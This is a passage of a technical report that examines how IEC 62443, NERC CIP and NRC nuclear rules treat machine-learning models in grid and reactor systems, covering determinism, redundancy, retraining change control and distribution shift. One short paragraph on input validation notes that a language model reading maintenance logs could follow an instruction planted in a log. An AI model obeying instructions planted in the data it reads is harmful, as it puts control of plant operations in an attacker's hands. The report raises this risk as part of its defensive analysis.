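- Unpowered: the valve loses its signal and moves to its resting position.
- Hold: the valve stays at the last good setting.
- Fixed: the valve moves to a setting the owner chose in advance.
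- Dynamic: the controller picks one of these according to the state of the plant, since a setting that is safe at full power may be dangerous during start-up.

The requirement is the same at all four security levels. A controller that chose its valve settings partly at random could meet it, as long as the valve moved to the right position when the controller failed. The requirement therefore does not rule out any of the four properties.

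The requirement could still help with learned models. The product version applies when a component cannot maintain "normal operation as defined by the component supplier". A supplier could define normal operation narrowly, for example as a water flow within 5% of what a simple formula predicts, and have the controller switch to the fixed setting outside that band. But the standard does not require this, and a supplier that defines normal operation as "the program is running" also complies.

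Input validation is the other relevant requirement. Under Part 4-2, products must check the syntax, length and content of any input that directly affects their actions. According to the guidance, this is a security requirement and does not cover human error, such as a legitimate number outside the expected range. Suppose a technician enters 25 degrees into the demand forecast when the weather service predicts 35. The software accepts the number because it has the right format. The original two-weight model then forecasts 43,600 MW instead of the 55,600 MW it would have forecast from the correct input. The requirement also does not include checking whether an input resembles the training data.

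The guidance fits language models better where it tells developers to screen inputs to interpreters, so that the software does not treat data as commands. A language model that reads maintenance logs could similarly follow an instruction that somebody has typed into a log. Screening is much harder for a language model, however, because it reads everything as text, whereas a developer can mark where the data start and end in a database query.

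The Civil Infrastructure Platform (CIP), an open-source Linux project unrelated to NERC's CIP standards, assessed its software against both requirements. For input validation, an outside firm sent malformed messages over four network protocols, and the software passed. The project marked deterministic output "not applicable" because a general platform has no outputs of its own, and left that requirement to whoever builds a product on the platform. A learned model in that product could pass the same kind of input test without anyone examining its outputs.

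European standards bodies are revising part 4-2 of IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (2019) to bring it into line with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A draft amendment of March 2026 would add acceptance criteria and modify both requirements. Until it is adopted, safety engineers may mistake the word "deterministic" for a guarantee of repeatable behaviour. BSI's *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025) sensibly lists "System is deterministic" among the assumptions to examine when the two disciplines work together.

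### Timing and repeatability in nuclear rules

Nuclear rules are much closer to the everyday meaning of "predictable". The *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria Applicable to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* points out that a learned model needs a digital platform to run on, so it has to meet the requirements for instrumentation and control systems. In its review guidance for the NuScale small reactor, the NRC treats predictability and repeatability as a basic design principle. A safety system must produce the same outputs for the same input signals, and do so within a known time.

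The time limit comes from the accident analysis. If a reactor has to begin shutting down within two seconds of a pressure rise, the company must show that the computer always reads its sensors, decides and acts within that time. Designers who work to IEC 60880 usually choose a program that repeats the same steps in a fixed cycle, so that a flood of alarms during an accident cannot slow it down.

A small frozen neural network suits this rule well because it does the same number of multiplications for every input, so its running time barely changes. A language model that reasons before it answers does not suit it, because its running time depends on how many tokens it generates. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, the length of one model's answers had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens across hardware and batch settings, which is three minutes at 50 tokens a second.

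The repeatability rule excludes sampling in a safety system, along with any numerical variation that changes the output. Numerical variation should be manageable there, because a protection computer would use one type of chip and serve a single customer. The rule does not exclude training variation, provided the plant installs one frozen model and keeps it.

Repeatability alone would not get the model approved. Guidance on safety software published by ONR says it is widely accepted that an assessment cannot stop at verifying and testing the finished product. Reviewers also examine how the developers got from the specification to the code. Unpredictability on untested inputs is an obstacle at this stage because no specification determined the weights and reviewers cannot trace a particular output back to a requirement.

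### Identical copies in redundant channels

A reactor protection system often has four channels, and a trip needs at least two of them to signal it. If each channel independently failed once in 1,000 demands, three or more would fail together about four times in a billion demands. The calculation does not hold if all four run the same faulty program.

The NRC's commissioners set a policy on this in 1993. A company must assume that a software fault disables the redundant channels just as an accident begins, and analyse whether the plant would still cope. If a safety function would be lost, the plant must have a different way to perform that function or another adequate one, and the backup must be unlikely to suffer from the same fault. The backup can be ordinary equipment of sufficient quality. Operators also need independent displays and manual controls in the main control room. In 2023 the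 commissioners broadened the policy to allow risk-based arguments and measures other than diversity. NRC staff guidance also lets a company set the concern aside if a device is simple enough to test with every combination of inputs and every sequence of internal states. A relay with a few switches might qualify, but the model with ten sensors would not.

| Requirement | Sampling | Numerical variation | Training variation | Unpredictability on untested inputs |
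|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 62443 deterministic output | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| IEC 62443 input validation | Allows | Allows | Allows | Allows, but blocks malformed inputs |
| Nuclear repeatability and timing | Excludes | Excludes if the output changes | Allows, for one frozen model | Allows |
| Nuclear software verification | Excludes | Excludes if the output changes | Allows, for one frozen model | Excludes in effect |
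| NRC common-cause policy | Does not address | Does not address | Does not address | Allows if the plant can cope with a failure |

Running the same learned model in all four channels raises the same problem as running the same program in all four. If the model misclassifies a particular pattern of pressure and temperature, every channel will probably misclassify it. Each channel has its own sensors, so the inputs differ slightly, but that helps only when the pattern is close to the model's decision boundary.

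A company might train a separate model for each channel with a different seed, but this may do little to prevent the channels from making the same mistakes. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), a study of medical diagnosis, cites a known result that two independently trained models disagree about as often as each of them is wrong. If two models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 5% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 9.5% of cases and both be wrong in 0.25%. If they disagree in only 5% of cases, both must be wrong in 2.5%, ten times as often. Protection models may behave differently from medical ones, but models trained on the same records are likely to share the gaps in those records.

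The usual reply is to put a conventional backup behind the model. If a simple pressure switch can shut the reactor down in time, it doesn't matter that all four copies of the model missed the rise. The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators favour conventional systems around AI for a similar reason, and the NRC's policy already accepts such backups for ordinary software. American reactors also have some of the equipment, because since 1984 the NRC has required certain safeguards that are diverse from the normal trip system, in case that system fails.

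This reply is convincing when the backup has its own sensors and can do the whole job alone. The backup then provides most of the proven safety, and the company has to justify the model with other benefits, such as an earlier warning. The model might add some protection, since it would probably not share a programming error with the conventional channels. But a conventional backup cannot prevent needless trips, as with a learned relay.

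Neither IEC 62443 nor the CIP standards require a diverse backup of this kind. A utility that installs the same learned relay on every line can therefore comply with both while all its relays share one weakness.

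## Retraining and change control

A plant that keeps using one frozen model can meet the nuclear rule on repeatable outputs, but retraining replaces that model with a different one. In the imaginary control centre, retraining raised the forecast for a 35-degree day by 2,350 MW without any change to the program's code. Change control means recording what is on a system, approving and testing each change, and checking for unapproved ones. The CIP standards, IEC 62443 and the nuclear rules all require some form of change control, but it is often unclear what they require when only the model's weights change.

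### What a CIP baseline records

The rule for the grid is NERC's *CIP-010-4*. It applies to high- and medium-impact BES Cyber Systems and to certain computers associated with them, such as Protected Cyber Assets. A company with only low-impact systems is exempt. For each computer, or group of computers, the company writes down a baseline configuration with five items:

- the operating system and its version, or the firmware if the device has no separate operating system
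- commercial or open-source application software that someone installed intentionally, with its version
- any custom software
- the network ports through which other machines can reach the device
- the security patches that staff have applied

Before making a change that departs from the recorded baseline, the company must work out which of its security controls under CIP-005 and CIP-007 the change could affect. CIP-005 covers the network perimeter, and CIP-007 covers matters such as ports, patches, malware and passwords. The company must also authorise and document the change, check afterwards that those controls still work, and update the baseline within 30 days.

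On high-impact BES Cyber Systems, the company must test each change before installing it, where technically feasible. It must also look for changes to the baseline at least every 35 days and investigate any unauthorised ones. On both high- and medium-impact BES Cyber Systems, it must check who supplied an operating system, a commercial or open-source program or a patch, and that nobody has tampered with it, if the supplier offers a way to do so.

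### A forecast retrained every month

Suppose the forecasting server sits inside a high-impact security perimeter, which makes it a Protected Cyber Asset. Each month, engineers retrain the model and copy the new weight file over the old one. The operating system, commercial software, ports and patches stay the same, so CIP-010-4 covers the change only if the weights count as custom software.

The requirement does not mention weights. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2023) reprints the drafters' explanation that custom software in the current standard may include scripts and other software that a company developed for a specific task. This supports treating the weight file as custom software, since the engineers made it for one task and installed it on purpose. On the other hand, NERC's definition of a Cyber Asset lists software and data separately,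 and the baseline covers only software. The forecasting program reads its weights from a file much as it reads the day's temperature, so an engineer could reasonably call them data.

Companies must record the version of commercial and open-source software, but the item on custom software does not mention versions, so a baseline entry that reads "load forecast model" would still be accurate after every retraining. If the utility had bought the same model from a vendor that issued a new version number each month, the utility would have to record each new version.

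| Duty in CIP-010-4 | If the weights are custom software | If the weights are data |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise and document the change | Yes, if the baseline identifies the version of the file | No |
| Check the security controls it could affect | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Test before installation | Not on this server, only on high-impact BES Cyber Systems | No |
| Verify the source | No, because this duty leaves out custom software | No |
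| Look for unauthorised changes every 35 days | Yes, if the baseline identifies the version of the file | No |

Even on the strictest reading, nobody has to check the forecast. A year of retraining would produce twelve records correctly confirming that the perimeter and passwords still worked, but none would have to include the 2,350 MW rise in the forecast for a 35-degree day.

Monthly retraining can also hide a mistake from the monitoring. Suppose staff compare the server with its baseline on May 30 and again on July 4, and an engineer installs the wrong weight file on June 3. The retraining on July 1 replaces that file, so dispatchers use the wrong model for four weeks and the July 4 check misses the error.

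A company can remove most of the doubt by recording the weight file's version and checksum (a short code computed from the file that changes if its contents do) in its baseline. But this adds twelve sets of records a year in which an auditor could find an error, so a cautious compliance department may prefer to classify the weights as data.

### The version without a baseline

FERC (2026) approved a replacement, CIP-010-5, as one of 11 standards revised for virtualization. It becomes mandatory on July 1, 2028, according to ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026* (2026). Companies may adopt the revised standards early, at six, 12 or 18 months after FERC's order took effect on May 26, 2026. The first of those dates fell in late November, so a few utilities may already be following the new text. The rest will keep their baselines until they switch or the new standard becomes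 mandatory.

CIP-010-5 does not require a baseline. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) argues that authorising a change is a security objective but updating a record within 30 days of it is not, and that the baseline mainly served to define which changes needed authorisation. A list of installed software is also less useful when programs move automatically from one virtual machine to another. Companies may still choose to use baselines.

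NERC's *CIP-010-5* instead requires a company to authorise changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls" serving CIP-005 or CIP-007. The company defines which controls these are. Retraining the demand forecast therefore probably requires no record, because a forecast is not a security control and new weights do not change a firewall rule or a password policy.

The way engineers package a model could still affect whether the company has to assess each retraining, even though the model's forecasts are the same either way. NERC's examples of changes that may alter a control include installing or updating software, and the drafters did not want to exclude containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. If engineers put the weights in a container, each retraining produces a new software image, and the company has to consider whether that image affects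 a control. If they keep the weights in a separate file, the company may reasonably decide that no such assessment is needed.

The harder case is a learned model that is itself a security control, such as a detector that flags unusual traffic. The drafters considered a similar case, antivirus programs, which receive regular files of new "signatures" to recognise. They decided that a company need not authorise these routine updates, because they do not alter how the control behaves. A company that used this reasoning to exempt a detector's new weights would be making a weak comparison, because a new signature usually adds one threat to the list, while retraining can change the detector's response to every input and might make it miss an intrusion it used to catch.

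The new version still requires high-impact systems to be checked every 35 days for unauthorised changes in seven categories. One category is the installation, removal and updating of software. According to the 2023 draft, this category is meant for executable code, and a weight file is not executable.

### Updates on a vendor's computers

Ampyx Cyber argued in September 2026 that when a model runs on a vendor's computers, the utility may have nothing to record. A vendor may turn on a feature in a product the utility approved two years earlier, an employee may connect an approved tool to new data, or a model update may change the recommendation on an operator's screen. The staff who approve changes may not hear about any of these. If a vendor retrains a forecasting service overnight, the dispatchers' computers have the same software, ports and patches the next morning but receive different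 forecasts through the same connection.

The consultancy's reading of CIP-010-4 is sound, but its evidence does not show that such updates have harmed a utility. The three incidents it cites all happened outside the sector, and none involved a vendor changing a model without notice. The gap in CIP-010-4 also matters less for cloud services, because a day-ahead forecast in a vendor's cloud would have no baseline even if the standard covered model weights.

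The gap matters more when a vendor updates a model on the utility's own server. If the update is a new version of a commercial program, the baseline changes and the utility must authorise the change. If the vendor replaces only the weights and keeps the version number, it is unclear whether the baseline has changed, as with the utility's own monthly retraining. The utility also may not know that the weights were replaced.

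CIP-010-4 gives the utility little help in finding out when a vendor has updated a model. It requires utilities to verify software sources, but a note excludes contract terms and the vendor's performance from that requirement. FERC (2025) has ordered NERC to close gaps in its supply-chain risk standards, including CIP-010-4, and NERC's response is due in the first half of 2027. The revised standards could require utilities to seek notice of model updates, but they would still not bind vendors.

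In October, the consultancy Ampyx Cyber proposed a list of changes that should make a utility reconsider its approval of an AI tool. For a new model version, the utility should record the provider's name, the model's identifier and version date, the release notes, the validation results and a decision on whether to go back to the old version. For vendor-managed features, it should keep the contract's notice terms and know how to switch the features off. A utility with one forecasting service could do this easily, but one with AI features in dozens of products would first need an inventory of them, which the consultancy also recommends.

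If the vendor does not announce model changes, a utility could detect them by saving some past inputs and running them through the service again each week. A forecasting model that returns 57,950 MW for an input that used to return 55,600 MW has almost certainly changed. The check is less reliable for a language model, since its outputs can vary with the load on the vendor's servers even when its weights stay the same.

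### Patches and updates under IEC 62443

IEC 62443-2-3, a technical report the IEC published in 2015, divides the work of patching between the plant owner and the supplier. The supplier tests patches, including those for the operating system its product runs on, and tells customers which ones are compatible. The owner keeps an inventory, decides which patches apply, tests them and installs them when the process can tolerate it, for example during a planned shutdown.

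The guidance covers patches that fix bugs, reliability problems and operating problems as well as security weaknesses. A retrained model that corrects low forecasts on hot evenings fits this description fairly well, so an owner could handle each new weight file as a patch. Testing it would be harder, because retraining can change the output for nearly every input. For an ordinary patch, staff check that the fault is gone and that the rest of the program works as before, but with a retrained model they can't assume that any of its behaviour is unchanged.

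Part 4-1, published in 2018, covers the supplier's development process. The supplier must run configuration management with change controls and audit logs, and must give customers a way to verify the integrity of scripts, executable programs and other important files. A weight file is clearly important, so a customer should be able to confirm that its copy matches the one the supplier shipped.

The more detailed duties in part 4-1 concern security updates, which fix weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. The supplier must check that an update works and does not cause new problems. It must tell customers which versions the update applies to, how to install it and what they risk by not installing it. It must also let them confirm that the update is genuine, and it must set a policy on how quickly it delivers updates.

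Retraining a pump-monitoring model to improve its accuracy does not count as a security update. The supplier has to log the change in its own records, but these duties do not require it to tell the plant that the model now gives fewer warnings about worn bearings. The plant's owner would have to ask for that in the contract. A plant may therefore receive documentation for a one-line security fix but not for retraining that affects every output.

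### Changes without prior approval at nuclear plants

The main American nuclear rule on changes asks what a change could do to the plant, whatever form the change takes. A company that operates a reactor describes the plant and its safety analyses in a document called the final safety analysis report, and keeps the document up to date. The regulation 10 CFR 50.59 lets the company alter the plant from that description without prior approval from the NRC, on two conditions. The change must not require a new version of the technical specifications, which are the operating limits attached to the licence. It must also avoid all eight of the outcomes that the regulation lists:

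- a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident that the report already covers
- a more than minimal increase in the likelihood that equipment important to safety malfunctions
- a more than minimal increase in the consequences of such an accident
- a more than minimal increase in the consequences of such a malfunction
- the possibility of a new type of accident
- the possibility of a malfunction with a different result from those in the report
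- exceeding or altering a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material
- a departure from the calculation methods that the report describes

If any of these applies, the company has to apply for a licence amendment, which the NRC usually takes months to review. Otherwise the company documents its reasoning, makes the change and sends the NRC a summary at least every two years.

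A model that monitors a turbine-hall pump and emails an engineer would probably pass easily, as would each retraining, because neither affects a function that the safety analysis relies on. A learned controller that adjusts the water supply to a steam generator is harder to evaluate. Without a failure rate for the model, the plant's engineers would struggle to show that new weights had raised the likelihood of a malfunction only minimally, and they would have to show this again after each retraining. If a conventional limiter kept the water flow within a safe range, the engineers could base their evaluation on the limiter, and new weights would not change the result.

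The last outcome on the list would affect learned calculations, such as a model that predicts critical heat flux. A company may alter part of an approved method if the results are conservative or essentially the same. If engineers retrained the model on 500 extra laboratory measurements and its predictions for the plant's accident analyses moved by a tenth of a percent, they might be able to justify the change themselves. If the predictions moved by 5% in the unsafe direction, they would have to seek NRC approval.

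In November 2026 the NRC published draft changes to its guidance on digital upgrades under 10 CFR 50.59. Headwaters Wire's *NRC seeks comment on draft revisions to digital upgrade licensing guidance* (2026) reports that the draft would remove wording that seemed to bar companies from using the regulation to modify or replace the reactor protection system or the system that starts emergency equipment such as core cooling. The NRC said the old wording had given "a mistaken impression" that the guidance restricted such changes. Comments are due 30 days after the notice appeared on November 20, and the staff will then decide whether to issue the new guidance.

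Headwaters Wire's account of the draft covers digital technology in general and does not mention machine learning models. The guidance endorses a 2001 industry report, which the NRC evaluated using a 1997 review plan, so the underlying advice predates current machine learning. The draft encourages companies to use the latest versions of guidance documents. It also clarifies that one part of the guidance is meant to address common-cause failure in software.

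The draft would therefore make it easier for a plant to install a conventional digital protection system, but it would not change the list of outcomes or the rules for safety-related software, which would still be obstacles to installing a learned model. The main practical difference is that under 10 CFR 50.59 the plant's own engineers judge the change first and decide that no amendment is necessary, and NRC inspectors may examine their reasoning only after the installation.

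In June, the NRC (2026) issued a guide that accepts a risk-informed evaluation in place of the criteria in 10 CFR 50.59 for some newer reactors, those licensed under a particular industry method. Such an evaluation generally estimates how much a change adds to the plant's overall risk. This could suit a learned model whose failures do little harm, but an engineer still needs some estimate of how often the model fails.

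### Freeze, approve each time or approve a range

Operators can control retraining by freezing the model, approving each new version, or approving in advance a range of changes that engineers may make without asking again.

Freezing a model fits all the existing rules, because a frozen model changes no more than any other file on the server. However, a frozen model does not adapt when conditions change. If the imaginary control centre had frozen its demand forecasting model before the data centres opened, the forecast would be 2,350 MW too low on every 35-degree day until someone replaced the model. This is much less of a problem for a model of something that stays the same, such as how water boils on a fuel rod of a given design. A utility that uses a vendor's cloud can freeze a model only for as long as the vendor keeps the old version running.

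Approving each version keeps a person responsible for every change and gives staff a chance to catch new errors, but it takes staff time and delays deployment. If a review takes three weeks, a model that engineers retrain monthly is three weeks out of date when it goes into service. A utility with 20 such models would need 240 reviews a year, nearly one every working day, and reviewers may start to approve them without much thought. In a reactor, a model that needed a licence amendment for each new version could not follow a monthly schedule.

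The clearest published example of approval in advance comes from medicine. Since a change in the law in 2022, a maker of medical devices can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the US Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make to a learned model, how the maker will test them, and their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This approach takes more work at the start, and any change outside the plan still needs a review.

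Each refuelling of a nuclear reactor changes the arrangement of its fuel, and some operating limits change as a result. In 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began to let companies recalculate these limits for each fuel cycle without a licence amendment, provided they used methods it had already approved. A company could propose a similar process for retraining a model, with the NRC approving the training data, the fitting procedure and the tests. The comparison is imperfect because a reviewer can follow a physics calculation from its equations to its result, but can't tell from a fitting procedure what the next set of weights will do.

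Under CIP-010-5, a utility could also approve its retraining software once instead of approving each new file, because the standard's examples of acceptable evidence include records that authorise a system to make changes automatically. But the standard would only require the utility to show that its security controls still worked. The utility would have to set its own limit on how far the forecasts may move.

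Such a limit might let a new model go into service automatically if none of its forecasts for 50 saved days moved by more than 1,000 MW. In most months the model would pass without review. The retraining after the data centres opened, which moved the 35-degree forecast by 2,350 MW, would go to an engineer, who could see that the increase was right. Someone has to choose the 50 days well, because a limit on the average error could hide a large change on the hottest day of the year.

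A limit on how much retraining can change a model's forecasts works only if the software compares each new model with the version that a person last approved. If the rule instead allows each month's forecasts to differ by up to 2% from the previous month's, twelve 2% increases would raise them by almost 27% in a year without breaking the rule.

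## Distribution shift and the duty to keep checking a model

A limit on how far retraining may change the forecasts does not prevent errors in a model that nobody retrains. In the imaginary control centre, the forecasts are too low on every hot day after the data centres open, even though the model is the same one that engineers tested and approved.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) traces the problem to machine learning theory's assumption that live inputs keep coming from the same stable distribution as the training data. Methods that rely on this assumption break down when the distribution changes, as it always does in real applications.

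### How a frozen model goes wrong

Sensors can lose accuracy as they age. If the thermometer behind the temperature input starts to read two degrees low, the forecast for a hot day drops by 2,400 MW. Staff also replace equipment, and a new pump may vibrate differently from the old one. A monitoring model fitted to the old pump could raise alarms about a healthy machine or miss the early signs of wear. With the data centres, every input is still correct, but demand on a 35-degree day is higher than it used to be.

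Rare events cause a different kind of error, because the records contain nothing like them. Suppose the hottest day on record reached 40 degrees and a heatwave now brings 45. The straight-line model forecasts 40,000 + 23 × 1,200 = 67,600 MW. A decision tree averages demand over a group of similar past days, so it would treat this day like the 40-degree days and forecast about 61,600 MW. The two models could agree closely on ordinary days and still differ by 6,000 MW on this one, and there are no past records of such heat to show which is nearer the truth. This may be one reason ERCOT, whose forecasting tools are mostly tree-based models, adds a neural network's forecast in some extreme weather.

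A security team would find nothing wrong in any of these cases. The checksum of the weight file still matches the approved one, and the access log shows only authorised staff. The 35-day comparison shows no change in software, ports or patches. The weather data arrives from the right supplier by the right route, and a reading of 45 degrees passes input validation. These controls check whether a computer is still in its approved state, and it is, because the change happened in the thermometer, the pump or the customers' buildings.

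### How large the errors get

Grid operators notice distribution shift most in unusual weather. Just before Christmas 2022, an abrupt cold spell hit the eastern United States, and demand in PJM, the country's largest grid region, ran several thousand megawatts above the day-ahead forecast. That error does not measure distribution shift in any one model, because a control centre's forecast usually combines several models, a weather prediction and staff judgement. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, finds that traditional methods often fail to follow rapidly shifting demand, and it expects learned models that use weather, customer behaviour and live grid measurements to do better. That is plausible as long as somebody records the variable that is changing, such as data-centre demand, and the model receives it as an input.

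Detectors of abnormal plant behaviour depend heavily on what their developers counted as normal. In work the NRC published, researchers trained an anomaly detector for a boiling water reactor on four simulated hours at full power. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the plant's readings and then rebuilds them. It rebuilds familiar patterns well, so a large rebuilding error marks a departure from normal. The researchers showed that the method can detect departures from full-power behaviour. But a planned reduction to 70% power is also such a departure, and a summer with warmer cooling water might be one too. Engineers would need data from every normal state before using such a detector in a real plant. Otherwise, operators would soon learn to ignore it.

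The best measurements of the effect of distribution shift concern models that predict critical heat flux, the heating rate at which boiling water stops cooling a fuel rod properly. Decades of experiments provide measured values to check the predictions against. A prediction that is too high is dangerous because it makes the reactor appear to have more safety margin than it does.

The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency runs an international benchmark on this problem. Participants received 24,579 measurements published by the NRC, which came from 59 sources over 60 years and all used evenly heated vertical tubes. *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports on 48 models from 31 institutions, including one from the NRC. The organisers tested the models on 560 measurements that the participants had not seen. About 250 of these were outside the range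 of the training data, 219 because they came from tubes wider than 16 mm and 34 because their flows were faster than any in the training set.

Inside the range, the best models had errors two to three times lower than those of the standard lookup table, a large grid of values that engineers compiled from the same public data. In the wide tubes, the best models still halved the table's error. The table doesn't cover the fastest flows, so no comparison was possible there. But the models did much worse outside the range than inside it, and neural networks declined most in the wide tubes. Tree-based models seemed to hold up better. The organisers concluded that some models can extrapolate reasonably, which is encouraging, but a plant owner can't tell from this result in advance which models will.

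They also varied one input at a time while holding the others fixed. The models' outputs differed widely wherever measurements were missing, including in some gaps well inside the overall range of the data.

Reactor fuel consists of bundles of rods with water flowing between them, so a model trained only on tubes faces a larger shift when it goes into use. According to OECD NEA's *Task Force on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing*, the benchmark's second phase will include bundles after a first part on ring-shaped channels and unevenly heated tubes. Entries for that first part are due in September 2027.

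Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models*, have already tested six networks trained only on the NRC's tube data on 4,863 experiments with square rod bundles, without retraining them. The networks come with CTF, a code that simulates the flow and boiling of water between fuel rods, and were tested alongside three traditional methods. Some predict the critical heat flux directly, while others are hybrids, in which the network learns only a correction to an older method. Some versions also take the heated length of the channel as an input.

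| Method | Median error, tubes | Median error, bundles | More than 25% off, tubes | More than 25% off, bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table alone | 11.9% | 23.5% | 22% | 46% |
| Network alone, with heated length | 5.4% | 18.3% | 6% | 32% |
| Table plus network | 6.9% | 15.5% | 12% | 29% |
| Table plus network, with heated length | 5.1% | 21.8% | 6% | 43% |
| Bowring formula plus network | 7.7% | 28.7% | 15% | 57% |

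An engineer who chose by the tube results would have picked the table plus network with heated length. On bundles, that model was barely better than the table alone, and another model that had done slightly worse on tubes had the lowest median error. Heated length may be part of the explanation, since Le Corre and colleagues note that it correlates with critical heat flux in the tube data but does not cause it. But the standalone network did better on bundles with heated length than without it, so a simple rule about which inputs to leave out would not have identified the best model.

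These errors come partly from CTF, which had to calculate the local flow conditions before any method could make a prediction. One uncertain coefficient, for the mixing of water between neighbouring channels, can change the calculated margin by more than 45%. All nine methods tended to predict too low, which is the safer direction.

An earlier and much smaller test showed the opposite tendency. Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, compared models trained on tube data with eight experiments on one bundle. The best model, again a lookup table with a learned correction, had an average error of only +1.3%, partly because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Individual errors ran from −14.8% to +13.5% and averaged about 6.4% in size, and six of the eight were on the dangerous side. Eight experiments are weak evidence against nearly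 5,000, and the researchers used a mixing coefficient tuned to that bundle. Still, a company could not assume from either result that a model will err safely in its own fuel.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

One safeguard is to check each input before trusting the output, as Southwest Research Institute recommended in its advice to the NRC on fail-safe design. Software would compare each set of readings with the training data and switch to a conventional method when the two differ too much.

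The simplest comparison checks each input against its lowest and highest training values. This catches the 45-degree day but not unusual combinations. If the records include 35-degree hours and 3 a.m. hours but no 35-degree hour at 3 a.m., a range check would still pass one. A stricter test uses the convex hull, the smallest boundary without dents around all the training points, like a rubber band around pins in a board. *Deployment of Traditional and Hybrid Machine Learning for Critical Heat Flux Prediction* (2025) reports that 66 of 2,458 tube test points fell outside the hull, although the test data appeared to lie within the training ranges.

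The difference is much larger for rod bundles. Furlong and colleagues found that 67% of the bundle conditions lay within the range of every input, but only 49% lay inside the hull. Adding heated length as a fifth input reduced the share inside the hull to 36%, because each extra input creates more combinations that the data can miss. A hull can also have large empty spaces inside it, so the researchers measured how far each bundle condition was from the nearest tube measurement. The typical distance was almost 30 times that between neighbouring tube measurements.

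A model may still be right about an unfamiliar input. If engineers had used the lookup table for every condition outside the hull, they would have used it in at least half the cases, even though the best network was more accurate than the table over the whole set. In a grid emergency, when dispatchers most want advice, the readings are likely to be unfamiliar, and a strict detector would switch off the model advising them.

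A model can also give a wrong answer on a familiar input. The temperature on a 35-degree day after the data centres open matches dozens of earlier days, so checking the inputs would not reveal that demand has changed. Something similar happened with the bundles, where the main source of mismatch was a variable called heated equivalent diameter. For a tube, this is the tube's width, but in a bundle it describes the channel between rods. Even when a bundle's value falls within the range of the tube data, it describes a different shape, so a detector that compares only numbers would miss the difference.

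More sophisticated detectors exist, but many are themselves learned models, such as the autoencoder in the reactor example. They have the same problem they are supposed to solve, because what they treat as familiar also depends on the data they were trained on. Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory (INL) propose using novelty detection to establish whether new plant data are consistent with the training data. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) review such techniques as part of safety assurance for autonomous systems and see growing interest among safety engineers. But the National Academies list novelty detection among the components that still need benchmark data sets, so a plant owner has little basis for comparing one vendor's detector with another's.

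### Rules that might make someone notice

The security agencies and nuclear regulators advise owners to watch for drift, but the advice is not binding. Some of NERC's operating standards, which are outside the CIP family but just as enforceable, come closer to imposing a duty to keep checking a model.

TOP-010-1(i) applies to transmission operators, which run the high-voltage lines, and to balancing authorities, which match generation to demand. Both must have a procedure for setting criteria for the quality of their real-time data, showing that quality to the operator on shift, and resolving problems with the data's suppliers. Transmission operators need a similar procedure for the quality of the analysis in their real-time assessments, which check at least every 30 minutes whether the grid could survive the loss of a line or a power station. IRO-018-1(i) sets similar duties for reliability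 coordinators, which oversee wider regions.

The duty on analysis would cover a learned model that carried out part of a real-time assessment, without any change to the wording. But each company writes its own criteria. For a conventional calculation, a company could sensibly check whether the computer reached a solution and whether that solution fits the meter readings. A neural network always produces an answer, so checking only for a solution would never reveal a problem.

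These standards largely do not cover the day-ahead forecast, because it is not part of a real-time assessment and balancing authorities have a duty on data quality but none on analysis quality. TOP-002 requires them to plan for the next day, including expected demand patterns. It also requires a method for producing a five-day hourly forecast in extreme cold, which at least allows for the possibility that ordinary methods may fail in rare weather, but it sets no accuracy target. BAL-001 limits how far and how long a balancing authority may let generation and demand diverge, so a serious forecasting error could show up as a violation, but only after it had affected the grid.

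The nuclear rules put more weight on checking equipment after installation. According to the NRC, an application for an operating licence must include plans for maintenance, surveillance and periodic testing. The plant's technical specifications then set the intervals for tasks such as calibrating the pressure sensors in the protection system. This routine should catch an ageing sensor, which is one cause of distribution shift.

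Periodic testing would not necessarily catch distribution shift. In a typical test, technicians feed a known signal into a channel and check the response to find parts that have worn out or slipped out of adjustment. A frozen model has no such parts. It would give the same correct answers to the same test signals every 18 months for decades, even if conditions in the plant had become very different from those in the training data. To find the shift, staff would have to include recent plant measurements in the test.

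Some engineers want learned models to take over part of the testing. A report published by the NRC examines this for reactor coolant pumps, which push water through the core. It covers how to choose, train and verify a model that spots early wear, and how to estimate the model's uncertainty. If the model drifted after installation, the plant would be less able to notice a worn pump, so the model would need periodic checks too.

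Under 10 CFR 50.46, the NRC already requires companies to deal with model errors in one kind of calculation, the emergency core cooling analysis. A company must estimate the effect of any error and report it. This duty starts when someone discovers an error, and the rule does not require the company to look for shifts in its data.

From security level 2 upwards, IEC 62443-3-3 requires a control system to monitor its security mechanisms continuously and report breaches promptly. A plant can comply fully by setting up alerts for failed logins and unusual network traffic. Engineers could easily send a model's forecast errors to the same screen, but an assessor would have no reason to ask for this.

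### How far recalibration is a precedent

Plant staff have long dealt with faults that develop while the documentation stays the same. They recalibrate instruments on a schedule, and forecasters refit their formulas when the region changes. One view is that a learned model needs the same kind of routine and no new principle.

Older formulas also fail when conditions change, sometimes worse than machine learning models do. Bourisaw, McCants and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data*, tested several methods on evenly and unevenly heated tubes. With uneven heating, the error of the 1972 Bowring formula rose from 27% to 74%, and the lookup table's error rose from 20% to 36%, even with a correction for uneven heating. A neural network trained on evenly heated tubes also became much less accurate. These were preliminary calculations on data that the team later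 corrected, but they make it hard to argue that distribution shift is peculiar to machine learning. Nuclear engineers handle the weakness of older formulas with safety margins and limits on where each formula applies, and they could do the same for a learned one.

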